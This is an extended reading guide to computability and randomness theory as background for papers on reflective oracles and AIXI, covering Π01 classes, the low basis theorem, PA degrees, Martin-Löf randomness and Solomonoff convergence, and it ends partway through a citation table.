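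The books already on the list partly cover measure on infinite sequences. Leike and colleagues cite section 4.2 of Li and Vitányi for it, and Kusum's preliminaries state the definitions in a paragraph. Kusum's proofs also use conditional expectations and the monotone convergence theorem, both of which a first course in measure-theoretic probability covers.

Section 7.3 of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009) is a short introduction to learning by Bayesian players in repeated games. Anyone checking the 2025 proof will also need Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), because Wyeth and colleagues use its main theorem without proving it. The ten-page *Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, proves the result about Thompson sampling that both papers on the grain of truth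 use.

Cole Wyeth also lectured on reflective oracles in Sydney on 20 November 2025. The programme for the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, has recordings of some other talks, but not this one.

The paper by Fallenstein and colleagues is the best place to start, since its first four sections need almost no computability theory beyond oracle machines. Appendix D of the paper by Wyeth and colleagues is a safer source for the limit-computable oracle than the 2016 proof. Kusum's paper can come right after the definition of completion, because it uses the existence of the oracle and of a dominant predictor as known facts and needs no game theory.

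## Π01 classes and the low basis theorem

The search that Leike and colleagues use to find a limit-computable reflective oracle is a special case of finding an infinite path through a tree. Logicians have theorems about how hard such paths are to compute. These theorems can replace most of the search argument, and they also show that some reflective oracle is strictly weaker than the halting set K.

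### Trees and their paths

A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every prefix of each of its members. If it contains 0110, for example, it also contains 011, 01, 0 and the empty string. The tree is computable if a program can decide which strings belong to it. A path through the tree is an infinite sequence whose finite prefixes all belong to the tree.

A Π01 class, which many books call an effectively closed class, is the set of all paths through some computable tree. The tree acts as a list of constraints. A program can detect that a sequence breaks one after reading finitely many bits, because it reaches a string outside the tree, but no finite number of bits confirms that a sequence breaks none. The name comes from the single "for all" in the definition, which requires that for all n, the first n bits belong to the tree. The members of a Π01 class are infinite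 sequences, whereas the members of a Π1 set are numbers.

Every infinite binary tree has an infinite path, a fact known as weak König's lemma. To find one, we start at the empty string, which has infinitely many extensions in the tree, and repeatedly add a bit so that the new string still has infinitely many extensions. At least one of the two bits always works. This proof doesn't give a program for finding a path, because no program can tell in general whether a string has infinitely many extensions.

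### The consistent guessing problem

Scott Aaronson named the following problem "consistent guessing." The input is a program that either outputs a bit or runs forever. If it outputs a bit, we must answer with that bit. If it runs forever, we may answer either 0 or 1.

The solutions form a Π01 class. Let f(e) be the guess for what program e outputs when it runs on its own number. We build a tree that contains a string of length n unless some program e below n, run on its own number, outputs within n steps a bit that differs from the string's bit at position e. The paths through the tree are exactly the functions f that guess correctly whenever the program outputs a bit. No such f is computable. If one were, some program d would output 1 − f(n) on every input n, and f would guess wrong about d.

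Anyone who can decide halting can also guess consistently, by running the program if it halts and answering 0 if it doesn't. Aaronson asked whether guessing is strictly easier. Andrew Drucker had written up a proof that it is, but Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote three of the target papers, found his write-up hard to understand and worked out her own proof.

Suppose some program P could decide halting when given any consistent guesser. Then we could take any machine with oracle K and have P answer its queries, turning it into a machine N that uses a guesser instead. N halts with every consistent guesser exactly when the original machine halts. Taylor shows that a program can confirm that N halts with every consistent guesser by searching for a proof in a suitable propositional theory. The halting problem for machines with oracle K would then be c.e., so K could decide it, which is impossible.

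Trees make the middle step shorter. We keep only the strings in the tree of guessers on which N hasn't halted within as many steps as the string has bits. If N halts with every guesser, the remaining tree has no infinite path, so it is finite by weak König's lemma, and a program can find a length at which it has no strings.

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that logicians already call the degrees that can solve this problem PA degrees, and that her result is a special case of the low basis theorem. The commenter recommended Soare's textbook and said, without proof, that reflective oracles have low solutions too.

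### From limit computable to low

Georg Kreisel proved the weaker theorem that every nonempty Π01 class has a limit-computable member. A string has infinitely many extensions in a tree exactly when, for every n, it has an extension by n bits. For each n, a program can check the finitely many candidates, so the condition is Π1 and we can decide it using K. Starting from the empty string, we add a 0 whenever this leaves infinitely many extensions, and a 1 otherwise. This gives the leftmost path, which is computable from K and so limit computable by the limit lemma.

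We can also write down the converging guesses directly. At stage s, we guess that the path begins with the leftmost string of length s in the tree. As s grows, the first n bits of the guess can only move to the right, so they change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. The backtracking search for a reflective oracle works in much the same way.

But the leftmost consistent guesser is no easier to compute than the halting problem. It answers 1 only when the program outputs 1, so it decides which programs do, and that is enough to compute K. To show that guessing is easier than halting, we have to choose the path more carefully.

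A set A is low if K can compute its jump A′, the halting problem for machines that use A as an oracle. K isn't low, because it can't compute K′. No low set can compute K, because the set's jump would then be at least as hard as K′.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved the low basis theorem in 1972: every nonempty Π01 class has a low member. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, give the proof in half a page. We start with an infinite computable tree and consider programs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. For each program e:

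1. Let S be the set of strings in the current tree on which program e, with the string as its oracle, hasn't halted on input e within as many steps as the string has bits. A program that queries a position beyond the end of the string counts as not having halted.
2. If S is infinite, we replace the tree with S. Program e then never halts with any of the remaining paths as its oracle.
3. If S is finite, we keep the tree. Program e then halts with every remaining path, because a path on which it didn't halt would have all its beginnings in S.

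K can decide at each step whether S is infinite. All the trees are infinite and each contains the next, so by compactness, the same principle as in weak König's lemma, some path f lies in all of them. The decision made for program e determines whether e halts with oracle f, even though most of f is still undecided at that step. K computes all of these decisions, so it computes f′, and f is therefore low.

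Joseph Shoenfield had already found a member strictly below K in 1960, by applying Kreisel's theorem to pairs of sequences (f, g). In each pair, f is a path, and g differs at each position e from the output of program e with oracle f, whenever that program halts. These pairs also form a Π01 class, so K computes one of them. Since K computes g and f can't, f is strictly weaker than K.

In a sharper version of the low basis theorem, some member f is superlow. This means that a program can guess whether program e halts with oracle f, and a limit on how often the guess will change can be computed in advance. Diamondstone and colleagues give the limit as 2ᵉ⁺¹, or 1,024 changes for program 9.

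The low basis theorem gives a stronger result about consistent guessing than Taylor's proof does. Taylor shows that no single program decides halting from every guesser. The theorem shows that some guesser is low, and no program decides halting from a low guesser. In Simpson's terms, strong reducibility requires one program that works for every solution, while weak reducibility allows a different program for each. Since no program works for the low guesser, halting isn't even weakly reducible to consistent guessing.

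### PA degrees

"PA" stands for Peano arithmetic. A complete extension of Peano arithmetic is a consistent theory that contains its axioms and, for every sentence about whole numbers, either the sentence or its negation. A set has PA degree if it has the same degree as a complete extension. Equivalently, the set computes a consistent guesser, or it computes a path through every infinite computable binary tree. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* (2012) includes the path version, and *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of machine learning by inference from examples, uses the guesser version.

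We can use a complete extension of Peano arithmetic to guess whether program e outputs 0 or 1 on its own number. We guess 1 if the extension contains the statement "program e outputs 1 on its own number" and 0 if it doesn't. This works because Peano arithmetic proves the statement if the program outputs 1 and disproves it if the program outputs 0.

A consistent guesser can also find a path through any infinite computable tree. Suppose we have reached a string σ with infinitely many extensions in the tree. We write a program that checks longer and longer extensions until σ0 or σ1 has none left, then outputs 1 if σ0 ran out and 0 if σ1 did. If only one side continues forever, the guesser must choose it. If both do, either guess works. Following the guess at every step therefore gives an infinite path.

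By the low basis theorem, a single low set computes a consistent guesser and, from it, a path through every infinite computable binary tree. *Computability for the absolute Galois group of Q* (2023) has the same result for trees in which a string may have more than two continuations, as long as there are finitely many and a program can compute them. The tree of partial oracles in the 2016 paper is such a tree.

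### Reflective oracles as paths

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle only as limit computable, as does Kusum. The commenter's stronger claim follows from the low basis theorem, but that theorem is about binary sequences, while a reflective oracle assigns a probability to each query, so the derivation starts by encoding oracles as binary sequences.

We code an oracle by listing all queries, writing the probability that it answers 1 to each in binary as 0.d₁d₂d₃…, with 0.111… for 1, and interleaving the digits into one sequence. Every binary sequence then codes some oracle. Programs here only read the digits, which avoids the trouble of outputting them, and the first n digits of a probability determine it to within 2⁻ⁿ. Some oracles have more than one code, because ½ is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, but this doesn't matter.

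For a query (T, x, p), we can use finitely many digits of the code to calculate lower bounds for the probabilities of each oracle answer, and then use these to calculate a lower bound for the probability that T outputs 1 within n steps. This bound rises to λ(1 | x) as we read more digits and allow more steps. If λ(1 | x) > p, the oracle must always answer 1. A program eventually detects this inequality and then rejects the code if it has a 0 anywhere among the digits for this query. Similarly, if λ(0 | x) > 1 − p, the program rejects the code if it has a 1 there.

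Every violation therefore shows up after finitely many digits, so the codes of reflective oracles form a Π01 class. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists, so the class isn't empty. By the low basis theorem, some reflective oracle has a low code.

The machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts shows how the tree works. We ask the oracle whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above ½. The table covers the first two digits of the probability that the oracle answers 1.

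| First digits | Probability of answering 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to ¼ | Rejected: the machine outputs 1 at least ¾ of the time |
| 01 | ¼ to ½ | Kept |
| 10 | ½ to ¾ | Kept |
| 11 | ¾ to 1 | Rejected: the machine outputs 0 at least ¾ of the time |

At every greater length, once the machine has run for enough steps, only 100…0 and 011…1 remain, which are the beginnings of the two codes for ½.

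The argument also covers the stricter definition with a single threshold. Under this definition, if p is less than p′, the oracle can't both sometimes answer 0 at p and sometimes answer 1 at p′ for the same machine and history. A violation again shows up in finitely many digits, as a 0 among the digits for p and a 1 among those for p′. For larger alphabets, we can include the digits of the thresholds in the code and require that the thresholds add up to one.

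Compactness can replace the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem in the existence proof. At level n, we consider only the first n queries and run each machine for n steps, stopping early if it makes a query outside that list. Applying Nash's theorem to the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct gives consistent answers for this finite problem. Since each level has a solution and its constraints imply those at the level below, compactness gives an oracle that satisfies the constraints at every level.

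Trees and fixed points are connected through Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a square to itself leaves some point in place. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, reviews computable maps that leave no computable point in place and explains that Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over a weak system of axioms for computable mathematics. *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) is about the same equivalence in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must show how to construct it.

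In *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures*, Day and Miller prove a close parallel to the result on reflective oracles. They show that every PA degree computes a neutral measure, which is a probability measure for which every sequence is random. They also show that a neutral measure has no code of least degree. So we should say that a real-valued object has a low code, not that it is low, because its other codes may have much higher degree.

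### How hard is a reflective oracle?

In a list of open problems about AIXI, Cole Wyeth places the best achievable computability level of a reflective oracle above Δ1 and at or below Δ2, and asks for tighter bounds. Consistent guessing gives a precise answer.

Any reflective oracle can guess consistently. For a program e that outputs a bit or runs forever, let T be a machine that runs e and outputs the same bit. We ask the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle must answer 1 if e outputs 1, and 0 if e outputs 0. To guess without randomness, we read the oracle's probability of answering 1 from the code to within ¼ and guess 1 if the result is at least ½.

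Conversely, a consistent guesser can compute a path through any infinite computable binary tree, including the tree of codes. So a set can compute a code for some reflective oracle exactly when it has PA degree. A single program computes a code from any consistent guesser, and another computes a consistent guesser from any code.

Wyeth's upper bound, limit computability (Δ2), is then the best possible in the arithmetical hierarchy. No reflective oracle is estimable, because no consistent guesser is computable. We also can't approximate one from below only. Suppose we could, and let S be a machine that makes some query q and outputs the opposite of the answer. S outputs 1 with the probability that the oracle answers 0 to q. The approximations for queries about S would give rising lower bounds on that probability, and so falling upper bounds on the probability that the oracle answers 1 to q.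 We could then approximate the oracle from both sides, which would make it estimable. The same argument rules out approximation from above only.

A reflective oracle can be low, or even superlow, but for every code for a reflective oracle there is a code for another with strictly lower degree. A theorem in *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* implies that every PA degree has another PA degree strictly below it, and a set of that lower degree computes such a code.

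The way we search for a path also affects what that path can compute. The leftmost path through a computable tree has the same degree as some c.e. set, and Jockusch and Soare proved that every c.e. set of PA degree computes K. So if the 2016 search tries the possible extensions in a fixed order, the sequence of partial oracles it settles on computes K. This doesn't contradict the proof that machines can't use a limit-computable reflective oracle to decide halting. Those machines receive only the oracle's random answers, from which they can estimate its probabilities but can't recover the exact sequence of approximations that the search produced.

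By another basis theorem, every nonempty Π01 class has a member that is weak in a different way. This member is computably dominated, which means that every function it computes is bounded by some computable function. *Lowness, randomness, and computable analysis* notes that no noncomputable set is both low and computably dominated. Some reflective oracles therefore have low codes and some have computably dominated codes, but no code is both.

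A low oracle also makes prediction easier. A program can estimate the probabilities given by Kusum's predictor ξ from the oracle's code, so with a low code its predictions can't be used to decide halting, whereas those of Solomonoff's M can. Multiplying M's predictions gives M(x) for every string x. To decide whether n is in K, we wait until the approximations from below have passed half of M(x) for all strings x of length n. Suppose n entered K at some later stage t. From n alone, a program could then find t and a string x of length n whose approximation at stage t is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so M(x) would be less than 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. But because a program can compute x from n, M(x) is at least a constant times 1/n². These bounds contradict each other for large n, so such an n can't enter K after the wait.

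Optimal strategies in the reflective class have the same advantage, because their action probabilities are also computable from the code. By contrast, every near-optimal version of ordinary AIXI on Leike and Hutter's specially built machine can compute K. The reflective strategies are still only limit computable.

Wyeth also asks whether every limit-computable solution to the grain of truth problem that covers all estimable measures comes from machines with a reflective oracle. The basis theorems don't apply to other kinds of solutions, so this question is still open.

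### Where to read it

| Source | Trees and Π01 classes | Low basis theorem | PA degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soare, 2016 | Chapter 8 | Chapter 9 | Chapter 10 |
| Nies | Section 1.8 | Section 1.8 | Chapter 4 |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt | Chapter 2 | Chapter 2 | Chapter 2 |
| Diamondstone and colleagues | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 6 |

Readers don't need this material, because every target paper that uses a limit-computable oracle either relies on an earlier paper for the oracle's existence or proves it from scratch. It is still among the most useful additions a reader can make, and it can save someone like Taylor from reproving a known theorem.

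Soare's three chapters are the best choice for anyone who has read the selected sections of his first four, because they continue in the same notation and have exercises. Chapter 8 carefully explains compactness, which most of the proofs depend on. Chapter 9 is the most important of the three, and a reader of the target papers needs little from chapter 10 beyond the equivalent definitions of PA degrees.

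The survey by Diamondstone and colleagues is faster. Its first eight pages go from the definition of a tree to the proof of the low basis theorem, but readers must already be comfortable with oracle machines and the jump. Section 6 covers PA degrees. Sections 4 and 5 are a detour through a general method for constructing members of Π01 classes and through computable domination.

Nies treats trees alongside the topology of infinite sequences, as preparation for randomness. He reaches the low basis theorem quickly but doesn't cover PA degrees until chapter 4. Downey and Hirschfeldt cover both topics in their background chapter, where they call the low basis theorem "the most famous and widely applicable basis theorem". Their account is good for reference and includes many refinements that reflective oracles don't require. Simpson's free notes cover the basis theorems in sections 10 to 12 and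 are worth consulting on the difference between weak and strong reducibility.

A good exercise after any of these is to write out the tree for the stricter definition of a reflective oracle and check that each violation of the definition appears at a finite level.

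## Martin-Löf randomness and degree theory

Solomonoff's convergence theorem allows M to fail on a set of sequences of probability zero. To identify these sequences, we need a definition of randomness for a single infinite sequence. Nies's book and Downey and Hirschfeldt's book are both based mostly on the definition that Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. Both books, and Soare's older one, also cover a lot of degree theory that the target papers hardly use.

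### Sequences that pass every test

When we toss a fair coin forever, every individual sequence has probability zero, so we can't call a sequence nonrandom just because it is unlikely. Martin-Löf's idea was to call it nonrandom if it has an improbable property that a program can test for. A Martin-Löf test is a list of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each containing infinite sequences, with two conditions:

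- A single program lists, for every n, finite strings such that Uₙ contains exactly the sequences that begin with one of them.
- The probability of Uₙ is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is random if it fails no test.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) gives the example of a test that looks for a 0 at every third position. Let Uₙ contain the sequences whose bits 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 3n are all 0. A program can list the strings of length 3n with this property, and fair coin flips produce such a string with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The sequence 110 010 100 … belongs to every Uₙ if every third bit continues to be 0, so it isn't random, even if the other bits came from a coin. Every computable sequence also fails some test, because we can let Uₙ contain the sequences that share its first n bits.

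*Notes on random reals* (2012) includes a proof that one universal test detects every nonrandom sequence. A program can list all tests by running every possible listing program and ignoring any string that would raise the probability of a test's nth set above 2⁻ⁿ. Vₙ is the union of set n + 1 of the first test, set n + 2 of the second, and so on. Its probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻² + …, which is 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence that fails at least one test is in every Vₙ, so the set of nonrandom sequences has probability zero.

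The definition works for any computable measure μ if we use μ's probabilities instead of the coin's. Leonid Levin showed that a sequence is μ-random exactly when Solomonoff's prior M satisfies M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for some constant c and every prefix x of the sequence. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so no such hypothesis fits a μ-random sequence better than μ by more than a constant factor. On nonrandom sequences, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) tends to infinity. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) uses this fact to build an alternative to M.

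### Does M converge on every random sequence?

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee that M's predictions converge to μ's on every μ-random sequence, though this would be natural, since M itself defines randomness in Levin's version. The sequences on which they don't converge have probability zero, but some may still pass every Martin-Löf test. A program must be able to list the sets that make up such a test, and M's errors depend on its predictions, which no program can approximate from below.

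Theorem 5.2.2 in the second edition of Li and Vitányi's book (1997) nevertheless stated that the ratio of M's prediction to μ's tends to 1 on exactly the μ-random sequences. Vitányi and Li repeated the claim in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2000). Hutter pointed out in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003) that the proof assumes M(x)/μ(x) has a limit whenever it stays bounded. He offered 128 euros for a solution.

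*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) showed that the claim is false for some choices of M. It also showed that the predictions of every universal M converge on some nonrandom sequences, so the word "precisely" was wrong in both directions. Readers with the 1997 edition can rely only on the part of the theorem that says M converges with probability one.

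The counterexample uses a fair coin as μ.

1. We build a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the string so far, followed by 0, a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Otherwise it is 1. In both cases M gives the first n bits of α at most 2⁻ⁿ, the coin's own probability, so α is random by Levin's condition.
2. We read α as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. As our approximations of M rise, our guess for α can only increase, so we can approximate α from below.
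3. Let ν be the coin's distribution restricted to the sequences that, read as fractions, are less than α. Like α, ν can be approximated from below.
4. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, a 1 in that position would give a fraction above α. So ν predicts the 0 with certainty, while the coin gives it a probability of ½.
5. Let M′ be 8/9 of ν plus 1/9 of M. M′ is universal because it contains M with a fixed weight. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, M′ gives the 0 a probability of at least ⅔.

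Suppose α begins 1011, so α lies between 11/16 and ¾. All sequences beginning with 11 are at or above ¾, so ν assigns them probability 0, and after a first bit of 1 it predicts a 0 with certainty. In a random sequence, the pattern 01 starts at about a quarter of all positions, so the predictions of M′ never converge to ½. Normalising M′ doesn't help, since it can only raise the ⅔.

This is consistent with the loss bound. ν predicts every 0 of α better than the coin does but gives every 1 a probability below ½, so over the whole sequence it does no better than the coin. Milovanov gives a one-paragraph version of the argument that replaces α with Chaitin's number, the probability that a universal prefix machine halts on random input.

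Hutter and Muchnik have a second proof in which ν needs only a positive weight, not a large one, but it shows only that either M or the new mixture fails, without showing which. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter listed as open whether some universal M converges on every random sequence. *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that no universal mixture does, whatever its weights.

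One short part of their proof uses a copy of M that gives a string no probability once the string has a 1 where the rule for α gives 0. The copy is lower semicomputable, so the mixture M contains it with some weight w. Along α the copy agrees with M, so Bayesian updating never reduces its weight. But whenever the next bit of α is 0, the copy loses all the probability that M gives to a 1. M's predictions for 0 and 1 therefore add up to at most 1 − w · M(1 | history), which stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The coin's predictions add up to 1, so M can't converge to them.

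Lattimore and Hutter also prove the harder result that M's probability for the bit that actually occurs fails to converge to ½. They leave open the case of universal semimeasures that aren't mixtures. Saarinen summarises their theorem too broadly, as covering every Solomonoff predictor. He also extends one of their results, and Hutter and Muchnik's, from the coin to other computable measures that always give each possible next bit a probability between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed positive ε.

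The failure matters little in practice for an agent whose data come from a computable source. Hutter and Muchnik show that M's total error is very unlikely to go far above the bound on its expected value. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of M's probabilities and those of the source. For a source with a 20-bit description, ignoring constants, the expected sum over all time is at most 13.9, and the chance that the sum reaches 23.9 is below 1%.

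### Predictors that converge on more sequences

Kenshi Miyabe proved that every universal M converges to the fair-coin measure on the 2-random sequences, which pass even the tests that a program can list with the halting set K as an oracle. α isn't 2-random, because K can compute it.

We can get convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence by giving up universality. Hutter and Muchnik construct a semimeasure W by mixing computable measures with semimeasures that lose almost no probability up to some length and then drop to zero. On long strings those semimeasures no longer contribute, so W behaves like a mixture of measures. But W doesn't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how fast it converges.

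Milovanov's predictor chooses a single hypothesis at each step, the computable measure Q with the lowest value of 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), where x is the history so far. Suppose the sequence is μ-random. Since μ is always a candidate, the predictor never chooses hypotheses much more complex than μ, so it has only finitely many to choose from. By Levin's condition, every hypothesis for which the sequence isn't random eventually has a higher value than μ, so the predictor stops choosing it. The remaining hypotheses eventually make nearly the same predictions, because Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their predictions on it converge to each other. The drawback of Milovanov's method is a much weaker error bound. For a 20-bit source it is about 20 billion times a constant, compared with 20 times a constant for M.

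Vovk's theorem also gives a new result about Kusum's predictor ξ, which uses a reflective oracle. Let A be a binary sequence that encodes the oracle, and suppose a sequence passes every μ-test that a program with access to A can list. Because ξ dominates μ, any set with small probability under ξ also has small probability under μ, so the sequence passes every such test for ξ too. A program with access to A can estimate both measures, so Vovk's proof, with A as an oracle throughout, shows that ξ converges to μ on this sequence.

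Any μ-random sequence X has a suitable A. Suppose instead that, for every code A, X failed the universal test that uses A. For each n, consider the collection of sequences that are in the nth set of this test for every A. The codes form a Π01 class, so by compactness a program can list the strings that define this collection. The collection has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. These collections therefore form an ordinary Martin-Löf test that X fails, which contradicts X's randomness. So for every random sequence, including the α that defeats M′, some reflective oracle gives a predictor that converges on it.

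### K-trivial sets

A single reflective oracle that works for all random sequences would be better. The argument would give one if some code A left every random sequence random, even for tests that use A. Logicians call such a set low for random, and Nies proved that these are exactly the K-trivial sets. A set is K-trivial if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the first n bits of the set, written as a sequence, have complexity at most K(n) + c. This means those bits are hardly harder to describe than the number n.

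No code for a reflective oracle is K-trivial. Every code has PA degree, so it can compute a path through any infinite computable binary tree. The sequences outside V₁, the first set of the universal test, are the paths through such a tree, and all of them are random. So the code computes a random sequence, which fails a test that uses the code. This rules out only one way of finding a single oracle for all random sequences.

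Every computable set is K-trivial. *Algorithmic Complexity and Triviality* (Triplett, 2014), a student report supervised by Nies, constructs a noncomputable K-trivial set. K-triviality is the best known of the lowness notions, which formalize different ways a noncomputable set can be nearly useless as an oracle. Other lowness notions are being low and being computably dominated. No target paper uses K-triviality, but readers of those papers can use lowness itself, which they will learn with the theory of trees.

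### A requirement injured and repaired

In 1944, Post asked whether some c.e. set is noncomputable but too weak to compute K. Twelve years later, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found such sets by building two c.e. sets, A and B, such that neither computes the other. It follows that neither set is computable, and that neither computes K, since K computes every c.e. set. (The Muchnik who worked with Hutter is Andrej Muchnik, a different mathematician.)

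The construction has to meet infinitely many requirements, in a fixed order of priority. Requirement R₀ is that program 0, with oracle A, doesn't decide B. R₁ is that program 1, with oracle B, doesn't decide A, and the later requirements cover all other programs in the same way. To meet R₁, we choose a number as a witness and keep it out of A until program 1 outputs that it isn't in A. Then we add it, which makes the output wrong. After that, we don't add any number that program 1 queried to B in order to meet a lower-priority requirement. We may still add one to meet R₀, which has higher priority.

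| Stage | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Program 1 asks whether 12 is in B, hears "no", and answers that 7 isn't in A | R₁ adds 7 to A |
| 15 | Program 0 answers that 12 isn't in B | R₀ adds 12 to B, which injures R₁ |
| 16 | Program 1 may now give a different answer about 7 | R₁ takes a new witness, 31 |
| 40 | Program 1 answers that 31 isn't in A | R₁ adds 31 to A |

The new witness is larger than every number that any run has queried, so adding it to A can't disturb R₀. R₀ never has to act again, and R₁ is safe from stage 40 on. If program 1 had never returned an answer for 31, or had returned that 31 was in A, we would have left 31 out of A, and program 1 would still have failed to decide A.

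R₂ can be injured up to three times, once by R₀ and twice by R₁, because R₁ can act again after R₀ injures it. In general, Rₑ can be injured at most 2ᵉ − 1 times. Triplett's text gives a smaller bound because it misses these repeated actions, but the proof only needs the number to be finite. More advanced priority arguments allow infinitely many injuries and are much harder.

No target paper uses the method. The backtracking search for a limit-computable reflective oracle has no competing requirements.

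### Minimal degrees, the lattice of c.e. sets and the analytical hierarchy

A degree is minimal if it is noncomputable and no degree lies strictly between it and the computable sets. Clifford Spector constructed one in 1956 by repeatedly thinning a tree. For each program, he chose a subtree on which the program's output is either computable or enough to recover the path. Minimal degrees matter little for reflective oracles, because every PA degree has another PA degree strictly below it, so no code for a reflective oracle can have minimal degree.

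The c.e. sets also form a lattice, since the union and intersection of any two c.e. sets are c.e. Logicians study which properties of a c.e. set they can define using only inclusion. Computability is one, because a c.e. set is computable exactly when its complement is also c.e. Leo Harrington showed that many-one completeness for the c.e. sets is another, which is surprising because the definition of completeness involves programs and reductions, and these aren't part of the lattice. But Leike and Hutter prove hardness by writing down a reduction, which doesn't require any facts about the lattice.

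The analytical hierarchy extends the arithmetical one by allowing quantifiers over functions as well as numbers. To say that a tree has an infinite path, we write "there is a function f such that, for all n, the first n values of f form a string in the tree". If the tree is binary, weak König's lemma lets us say instead that it has a string of every length, which only requires quantifying over numbers. No such replacement exists for trees whose strings consist of arbitrary whole numbers.

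We don't need a quantifier of this kind to define AIXI's value, even though the value is a maximum over all policies and each policy is a function. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, and there are finitely many actions and percepts, so we can work with finite plans. All of Leike and Hutter's upper bounds are therefore at Δ4 or below, and no target paper uses the analytical hierarchy.

| Topic | Main chapters | Shorter treatment |
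|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf randomness | Nies 3; Downey and Hirschfeldt 6 | Soare (2016) 11 |
| K-triviality and lowness | Nies 5 and 8; Downey and Hirschfeldt 11 and 12 | None |
| Priority arguments | Soare (1987) 7, 8 and 14 | Soare (2016) 7; Rogers 10 |
| Minimal degrees | Soare (2016) 12 and 13 | Soare (1987) 6; Rogers 13 |
| Lattice of c.e. sets | Soare (1987) 10 and 15 | Rogers 12 |
| Analytical hierarchy | Rogers 16 | Nies 9, for its use in randomness |

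For randomness, sections 3.1 and 3.2 of Nies are enough, or 6.1 to 6.3 of Downey and Hirschfeldt. Downey and Hirschfeldt is longer but explains how randomness relates to betting strategies and semimeasures, which is closer to universal prediction. Both books concentrate on the fair-coin measure. Sections 4.5.6 to 4.5.9 of Li and Vitányi (2008) cover other computable measures, and Milovanov refers readers to chapter 5 of *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, for a proof of Levin's condition. These sections are useful but not necessary, because the target papers state their convergence theorems with probability one or for every sequence.

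### Whether to read further

Cole Wyeth warns that some of his open problems about universal agents, particularly those involving recursion theory, may already be solved in mathematical literature he doesn't know, as happened with Aaronson's question about consistent guessing. Researchers also now use randomness to study Bayesian learners. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) uses two kinds of randomness to characterise when the forecasts of two computable measures converge. For semimeasures, how to define randomness is itself a research question. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) considers a candidate definition that makes every sequence random for a certain semimeasure.

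The other reason to read more is to work out exactly where objects sit in the hierarchy. Wyeth asks whether AIXI is complete for any level. If the question is about AIXI's optimal policy under many-one reductions, the answer is no for every level above Δ1, because any policy that is Σn or Πn is also Δn, and no complete Σn or Πn set is Δn.

The Δ levels above the first have no complete sets. Suppose X were complete for Δ2, and let D be the set of e such that program e, run on its own number, outputs a number outside X. An oracle for K decides whether the run halts and whether its output is in X, so D is Δ2 and some program d reduces D to X. By the reduction, d is in D exactly when program d's output on input d is in X, but by the definition of D, d is in D exactly when that output is outside X, which is a contradiction. The same proof works for the higher levels, with jumps of K in place of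 K.

An exact answer about the policy therefore has to use Turing reducibility, for example by showing that the policy has the same degree as K or K's jump. Upper bounds aren't enough. By Friedberg and Muchnik's theorem, even if optimal AIXI were proved limit computable and noncomputable, it could still be too weak to compute K.

However, Rogers, Soare's 1987 book, Nies, and Downey and Hirschfeldt total more than 2,200 pages, while the needed sections of Soare's 2016 book total under fifty. The target papers prove their lower bounds by designing environments that force an agent to reveal the answer to a hard question, and none of these books teaches that skill. Also, the known c.e. sets strictly between the computable sets and K were built specifically to be intermediate, so a natural object like AIXI may well have the degree of K or one of its jumps. The natural examples of intermediate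 strength, such as consistent guessing, are problems with many solutions, and the chapters on Π01 classes already cover them.

Most readers should therefore stop after section 3.2 of Nies. Someone trying to determine AIXI's degree should also read chapter 7 of Soare's 2016 book to learn how a noncomputable set can fail to compute K. The other chapters can wait until a specific problem requires them.

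## Reading routes compared

A reader who knows which chapters matter still has to decide where to start. The target papers' references suggest one starting point, and researchers' published advice suggests others.

### What the target papers cite

The table counts citations in six of the eight target papers, leaving out Leike's thesis and the long paper by Meulemans and colleagues. The last column lists what the 2015 and 2016 papers cite by number.

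| Book | Papers that cite it | Cited by number |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter, 2005 | 6 | Definitions 5.19 and 5.30; Theorems 5.21, 5.31 and 5.36; sections 5.1.2 and 5.10; equation 4.12; table 5.41 |
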